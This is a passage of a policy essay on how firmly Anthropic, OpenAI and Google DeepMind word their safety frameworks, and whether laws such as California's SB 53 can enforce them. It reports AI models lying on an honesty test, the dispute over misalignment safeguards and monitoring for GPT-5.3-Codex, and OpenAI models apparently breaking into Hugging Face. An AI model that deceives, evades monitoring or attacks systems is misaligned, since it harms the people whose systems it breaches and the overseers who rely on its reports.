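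Numbers like these would have made Anthropic's promise more precise. Version 1.0 applied ASL-3 to models that "substantially" increase the risk of a catastrophe, and honest people can disagree about what is substantial. But nobody can observe an annual risk of one in a million from a new kind of technology, so Anthropic's staff would have had to estimate it. Some of the company's discretion would have shifted from interpreting the threshold to estimating the risk, and a small change in assumptions could have moved the estimate across the threshold.

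IAPS partly addressed this by recommending that outsiders scrutinise Anthropic's test methods and individual results at ASL-3 or sooner, and that Anthropic tell government agencies when a model's risks reached a given threshold. It also wanted a government or industry body to eventually standardise the thresholds. These recommendations concern accountability, and the numbers would be much less useful without them.

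In *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, welcomed OpenAI's plan to test its models at every doubling of effective compute, because it considered Anthropic's less strict fourfold interval "potentially unsafe". It pointed to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computing power. A dangerous change might need only a threefold increase. If such a change began just after a test at 100 units and was complete at 300, Anthropic's next test, at 400 units, would come too late, while OpenAI's, at 200, would come when the change was half done.

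This is a good argument that OpenAI's rule was stricter, but it doesn't show that the rule was more binding, since a breach of Anthropic's rule would have been easier to prove. SaferAI also wrote that OpenAI "aims" to test at every doubling, although OpenAI's own verb was "will", so SaferAI evidently wasn't assessing the choice of verb.

Analysts can be imprecise even when they praise a policy for its precision. *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* called Anthropic's policy the "most concretely defined of the three" and quoted its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic adopted that sentence in 2024, and the earlier version 1.0 was more concrete about when training had to stop.

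### What a grade for compliance measures

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help the graders. One of the criteria is compliance, which they defined as how likely a company is to do what it has committed to. Graders should ask:

- whether it is clear who has to carry out the framework
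- whether those people have incentives to comply
- whether the company monitors them
- whether somebody else oversees the work.

None of the 21 indicators measures whether the company wrote "will" or "aim". The closest is clarity, which comes under transparency. Imprecise commitments score lower because two people could read the same one and disagree about what the company had promised. But an aim can be clear, so Google DeepMind's sixfold testing interval might score well here even though it is worded as an aim.

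A company that has promised very little can still get a good grade for compliance, so that grade alone doesn't show how far a company has restricted itself. If one developer promises to stop training until its security can keep out foreign spies, and an equally honest and well-run developer promises to write a plan, the second is much more likely to comply. It would also do better on feasibility, a separate criterion that covers how hard the commitments are to meet. The rubric makes up for this with another criterion, credibility, which covers whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it.

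Alaga and colleagues graded only five invented frameworks, to illustrate the method, and did not assess those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They suggested that others apply the rubric through expert surveys, rounds of grading and discussion, or audits. The choice matters for compliance because an expert with a copy of the framework can see whether it names a responsible officer, but only an auditor who can talk to staff can find out whether the company rewards people for following it.

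A high score for safety policies may reveal little about what a company has committed to do. Before OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* scored companies' statements for the 2023 British AI summit against the government's list of good practices. Anthropic received 82 percent and Amazon 58 percent. The scores reflect how many of the recommended practices each company described, and a company can describe a practice without promising to continue it.

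### Scoring and coding the language

Two newer studies measured the strength of the language. The first, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI's staff, scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". It gave Anthropic 34 percent overall, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Google DeepMind came just behind Meta, partly because of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". By contrast, a rating called AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5. SaferAI's staff attributed the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since other ratings also count things like safety research.

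The most relevant of the 65 criteria is whether a company has a clear policy of stopping development when its safeguards fall short. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 50 percent, and Google DeepMind scored 25 percent or less. Anthropic lost marks for weaker language about deployment, and OpenAI for saying nothing about withdrawing models already in use. These scores apply to the companies' 2025 texts. Google DeepMind had by then removed its sentence about a halt, so its low score does not assess the sentence that METR and Stein-Perlman had read.

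Elon Musk's company xAI also scored 50 percent for halting, although it had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Under the study's rule, the word "may" should have lowered its score further. It probably didn't because each score combines how firm a promise is with how much it covers, and readers can't separate the two from the percentage alone.

The same study offers some indirect support for METR. It records xAI's replacement of "would" with "may" in several places as a weakening, and describes the earlier version as using "would" for commitments. If "would" makes a commitment in xAI's framework, it is hard to see why it shouldn't in Google DeepMind's sentence about a halt.

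In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) coded individual commitments and tracked them across versions of a framework. Zhu ranked their wording from strongest to weakest: "must", "will" and "commit to"; then "intend", "aim" and "expect"; then "may", "could" and "consider"; and finally "recommend". All but "recommend" can mark a commitment. By this definition, Google DeepMind's first framework contained many commitments, including its aim to test every sixfold increase. Zhu and Stein-Perlman would still agree that "aim" is weaker than "will", so they differ mainly over whether to call it a commitment.

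Some of the rules bear on sentences that other readers have found difficult:

- Zhu puts plain descriptions in the present tense, such as "we test our models", on the top rung, on the grounds that a policy document uses the present tense to state standing commitments. This is debatable, because a company can describe what it does today without promising to do it next year.
- A list introduced by "including" guarantees every item it names, while one introduced by "such as" only gives examples. If the same goes for OpenAI's "would include", then testing at every doubling of effective compute was a minimum and not just an illustration.
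- The list of verbs that mark a commitment doesn't contain "would", so the codebook gives no direct answer on Google DeepMind's halt.

Zhu found 73 commitments in version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework. By version 2.0, Anthropic had strengthened 10 of them, weakened, removed or relocated 47, and left 16 without material change. Of the 41 commitments in OpenAI's beta, OpenAI strengthened 2, weakened, removed or relocated 30, and left 9 without material change. Both companies kept about 22 percent of their original commitments intact, so Anthropic's firmer language did not make its commitments more likely to survive the first major revision. Zhu's comparison for Google DeepMind begins with version 2.0 and doesn't cover what happened to the 2024 text.

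The coding probably makes the companies look slightly worse than they were, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Across all the companies in the study, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings or removals, or 70 percent without the mixed cases. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the coding, and no human apart from Zhu coded the commitments independently. Repeated runs gave very similar results about which changes were material, which shows that the procedure is consistent but not that its definitions are right.

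Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified what had changed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their first revisions did not clearly identify more than half of the material changes. For example, OpenAI promised in its beta to "continue to enable external research and government access", but made outside evaluation discretionary in version 2. OpenAI's published list of twelve changes did not include this one.

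Analysts' summaries can also blur the distinctions. A GovAI reviewer, for example, changed Google DeepMind's "recommend" to "commits to". GovAI was more careful about Anthropic's roadmap goals, noting that they were not hard commitments and that Anthropic thought falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. An analyst may write "commits" only because it is a convenient verb, so it is worth checking the company's original wording.

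### Disagreements about the text and about trust

The table sets out the verdicts that analysts gave on each company. An empty cell means that the work gave none.

| Analyst | Basis of the verdict | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | Shared themes | Commits to halt, requires regular tests | Commits to halt, requires regular tests | Commits to halt, requires regular tests |
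| Stein-Perlman, 2023 and 2024 | Wording and precision | | Ties decisions to results "in a prespecified way", but "clearly underspecified" | No commitments |
| *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* | Expected conduct | | Vague in places, relies on OpenAI to honour its spirit | |
| *Taking control* | Discretion | May break its policy "at its own discretion" | | |
| IAPS | Precision and accountability | Needs verifiable thresholds and outside scrutiny | | |
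| SaferAI | Strictness of testing | "Potentially unsafe" | Substantially better | |
| *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* | Precision | "Most concretely defined of the three" | | |
| Alaga and colleagues | Clarity and likely compliance | | | |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Policy on halting, 2025 texts | 50% | 50% | 25% or less |
| The same study | Governance, 2025 texts | 49% | 35% | 12% |
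| Zhu | Commitments of any strength in the earliest version traced | 73 (version 1.0) | 41 (beta) | 33 (version 2.0) |
| *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) | Accountability | Failing | Failing | Failing |

Few of these rows contradict each other, because few measure the same thing. SaferAI could prefer OpenAI's testing interval while another reader found Anthropic's policy more concrete, and both could be right. Zhu's counts don't rank the documents by firmness either, since a long document full of "may" would score well.

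METR and Stein-Perlman contradict each other about the text, and rereading two sentences can settle most of their disagreement. Whether OpenAI's "would include" sets a minimum is also a question about the text, though a harder one. Knowing more about the companies' motives would help only a little with questions like these, because they concern what a reader was entitled to expect.

One way to identify a disagreement about trust is to ask whether firmer wording would have settled it. If Google DeepMind had written that it "will" test at every sixfold increase, Stein-Perlman would have had no complaint about the verb. But firmer wording would not have answered the objection in *Taking control* that companies shouldn't be managing these risks in the first place. It would also have done little to reassure the sceptics who doubted that Anthropic would pause for long while its rivals carried on.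 Mowshowitz's worry about OpenAI is partly about the text, since tighter rules would have left less to the company's good faith, and partly about whether the company has that good faith.

Accountability is separate from both. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gave all three companies' voluntary commitments its lowest assessment because "no forum exists before which labs must justify safety decisions." Neither better drafting nor a more honest chief executive would change this. The governance scores in the SaferAI study measure only the oversight that companies have written into their own frameworks. Anthropic did best there, with a Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting of breaches, and roughly annual outside reviews of whether it follows its procedures. Google DeepMind did worst of the three. Its 2025 revision had replaced the names of three internal councils with the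 phrase "appropriate governance function", which makes it difficult to know which body to hold to account.

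## Could anyone outside the companies enforce the wording?

In 2023 and 2024, no American or European law required an AI developer to follow its own safety framework. California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Anyone trying to enforce the wording of Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework would have had to rely on general law about misleading statements, contracts and broken promises. Since January 2026, California law has offered a more direct way to enforce a framework, though Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by writing separate documents for that law.

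### Misleading the public

Consumer-protection law was probably the most promising of the general routes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Privacy policies are the nearest precedent, since many companies first posted them voluntarily. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, a 2014 article by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, describes how the FTC first held companies to what they had written and gradually developed more general standards.

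A safety framework would be harder to enforce this way. Someone may well choose a shop because it promises not to sell her address, but probably few people subscribed to Claude because Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 on time. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order and can then fine the company for breaking it.

California's courts have read the state's false advertising laws broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court held that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, although they weren't ordinary advertisements. A policy that an AI company publishes to reassure the public might be covered for the same reason. But since 2004, private citizens have been able to sue under these laws only if they have lost money or property, so a case about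 a safety framework would probably need a public prosecutor.

The companies' wording would matter a great deal in such a case. If Anthropic had carried on training when its policy required a pause, a regulator could have compared its conduct with the words "we commit to pause." Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to" run its tests on schedule, which would be false only if it had no such aim. To prove that, a regulator would need internal records showing that nobody had planned to meet the schedule. Because the word "exploratory" signals that the plan may change, it would also be hard to argue that readers were misled about how firm it was.

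Shareholders faced a similar obstacle when they sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the company's ethics code. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code was aspirational and was not a claim that everyone was complying with it.

Plain descriptions can be riskier for a company than promises. If it writes "we test our models every month" but doesn't, the statement is false, whereas a company that breaks a promise can say it meant to keep it.

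### Contract and reliance

A contract normally requires somebody to accept an offer and give something in return. An advertisement can be an offer. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company promised £100 to anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the ball and caught influenza, and in 1892 an English court awarded her the £100. Anthropic's 2023 framework sounded just as serious, but it didn't ask its readers to do anything, so they had nothing to accept.

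American courts have been unsympathetic to contract claims based on general company policies. In 2004, a federal court in Minnesota rejected such a claim by Northwest Airlines passengers, whose records the airline had given to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. The court held that general statements of policy aren't contracts, and noted that the passengers didn't claim to have read this one. Both objections would apply to most people who might sue over a safety framework. The word "commit" would weaken the first objection a little, while "aim" and "exploratory" would strengthen it. A large customer could avoid both objections by writing the framework into its own contract with the developer.

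American courts sometimes enforce a promise even though the promiser got nothing in return, if the promiser should have expected someone to act on it and someone did. This doctrine, promissory estoppel, is close to Scanlon's account of promising. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, defines a promise partly by whether the words justify the listener in understanding that the speaker has made a commitment. "We commit to" easily meets that test, but "aiming to" probably doesn't, and a reader who relied on a plan labelled "exploratory" would struggle to show that relying on it was reasonable.

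An employee might have the strongest claim. Suppose an engineer turned down a better-paid job in 2023 because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic then dropped the promise in 2026. She could show that she relied on the promise and lost money. But Anthropic had published a procedure for its board to change the policy, so a judge might well decide that she should have known the promise could change. If she won, the court would most likely award her some compensation, and would be very unlikely to order Anthropic to stop training a model.

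### Three laws about frameworks

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the new law.

The California Legislature requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for their frontier models, and to review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, so outsiders may not learn of a change until a month after the company makes it.

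Only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General can also sue over a materially false statement about compliance. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements made in good faith, if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover the breach itself, but it helps a company with an ambiguous framework, which can say it honestly believed the lenient reading.

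New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the amended version, which is close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The most important difference from California's law may be that New York's Department of Financial Services can write its own rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad.

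The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, implement it, assess it at least once a year and record how and why it changes. It must give the EU's AI Office the full text and any updates within five working days of confirming them, but the public may see only a summary.

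| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
| Changes to the framework | Published with a justification within 30 days | Similar to California | Recorded with reasons and sent to the AI Office |
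| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is for breaking the Act, because breaking the Code is not itself an offence. It is still by far the largest penalty. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined 3 percent of that, or $600 million. California's $1 million penalty is too small to deter such a company by itself, but a state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents.

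### Whose standard?

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own rules but leaves it largely free to choose them. Suppose one developer writes that it will stop training until its security can withstand foreign spies, and another writes that it applies "appropriate" security. If both keep training with mediocre security, California can penalise the first but would struggle to penalise the second, although the danger is the same. Both would breach a fixed standard, such as a legal minimum for the security of model weights.

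xAI found out how exposed a precise rule can leave a company. In August 2025, it published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. About a week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, treated the release as a plain violation. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but anybody could compare the two numbers. A company that had written "acceptable levels of honesty" would have been much safer from criticism.

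The European Code is partly a fixed standard. Its signatories must cover four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, and may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. When OpenAI wrote its compliance framework, it had to return to persuasion, which it had dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defined no tiers for it, though it did for the other three risks. The Code made OpenAI address manipulation but had little effect on how much it promised.

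There is a reasonable case for leaving the content to companies. Gallagher cites AI policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards. She agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but points out that listed companies don't write their own accounting rules either. In the United States, an expert nonprofit body writes them under a federal regulator's supervision.

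### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

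The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about a requirement in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability internally at large scale. The Midas Project took the requirement to cover every such model. OpenAI said it covered only models with High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that autonomy.

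In its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It also admitted that its monitoring of the model's internal use, which had been running for five months but reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, was not adequate for the kind of safeguards report that would be needed. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI has admitted most of the facts that a prosecutor would have to prove.

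Several outsiders thought the stricter reading was clearly right. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The obvious weakness in OpenAI's explanation is that a company ought to settle an ambiguity about a safeguard before it releases the first model the safeguard might apply to. Instead, OpenAI announced its preferred meaning in that model's safety report and promised to clarify the framework later. But companies do write sentences that fail to say what they meant, and OpenAI at least disclosed the problem without waiting for critics to find it.

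Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The same system card reports that a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This doesn't prove that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, but it is some evidence that it did.

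OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable. On autonomy, it relied on having no evidence that the model had reached the relevant level. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the allegation appears to be public. A court could still decide what the sentence meant, which nobody had clear authority to do when the frameworks were purely voluntary. The good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied, but it would not be a defence if a court found that OpenAI had broken the framework.

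The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that a model that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts went further, saying the models seemed to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. But Johnston thought OpenAI might be able to dispute this, because the definition of Critical refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones in this attack may not have been severe enough.

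California's Attorney General opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by *Politico*. The investigation is separate from the February allegation. The Attorney General can rely on more than SB 53, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement with his office when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. Unlike the promises in a framework, these commitments were made to a specific party, his office, which can complain if OpenAI breaks them.

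### Do companies write more cautiously when the text is enforceable?

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to satisfy the law, so their better-known policies are less directly tied to it.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said that the RSP would remain "our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company will use separate documents wherever legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

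OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California's law. The document contains a lot of loose language. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts, applies "appropriate" safeguards, and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

The new document defines its highest tier for cyberattacks almost exactly as the Preparedness Framework defines Critical, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that tier. It also omits the rule about misalignment safeguards that caused the dispute in February. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that the rule was in a voluntary document. The Midas Project could reply that OpenAI says the two frameworks together set out its practices, and refers readers to the older one for details of governance, but it would find the argument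 harder to win than it was in February.

OpenAI did include some firm rules. A model "is not deployed" if its remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce them. The company also promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, the period California's law allows. It was evidently willing to make firm commitments on procedure, and on deployment as long as it decided which risks were acceptable.

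There are innocent reasons for having two documents. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic is mainly concerned with much larger disasters. The law also requires companies to cover matters such as reporting incidents, which would clutter a policy about catastrophic risk. Companies were also wording their frameworks cautiously before any such law applied to them, as Google DeepMind's first framework shows. Anthropic gave competition, not legal liability, as its reason for dropping the promise to pause.

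I think the evidence shows that Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided putting all of their voluntary rules into the documents that California can enforce, but not that SB 53 made the voluntary policies weaker. Anthropic had argued that the law would ensure that commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly", and it was right about that. Two months later it openly gave up its promise to pause, and no law prevented this because the promise was in its voluntary policy rather than in the enforceable document.

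Binding rules can also affect how a company judges its models. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A fine would add to that pressure, so enforcement works best when somebody outside the company can check its judgement of the model as well as the wording of its policy.

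GovAI considered honesty about a company's constraints better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". That is a good reason not to demand the strongest possible wording from every company. It is a less persuasive defence of keeping voluntary promises separate from enforceable ones, because a company that expects to keep its voluntary rules risks less by making them enforceable.

### The White House accord

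On 29 September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

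The accord could nevertheless supply an independent check on compliance, which SB 53 lacks. California relies on companies to report honestly on their own compliance, and its Attorney General may not learn of a breach unless a company or a whistleblower discloses it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to independent audits. If an auditor found that OpenAI had broken the framework it wrote for California, and the finding reached the Attorney General, he could act on it even though the audit was voluntary. Much depends on what the auditors examine, and an audit against a vague framework would probably find that the company had complied.

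Trump also plans to create a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times. The board could set a common standard instead of leaving each company to write its own, but unless that standard gained legal force, a company that fell short of it would break only a voluntary promise.

The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In March, however, it recommended that Congress override state laws on AI without creating a federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress did that before making the accord binding, California could lose its power to enforce the frameworks, again leaving enforcement mainly to the companies themselves.

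OpenAI has moved the other way, at least in public. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). One expert suggested that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by making it harder for competitors to catch up. Even if that was part of the motive, a stricter law would also bind OpenAI, which couldn't amend it.
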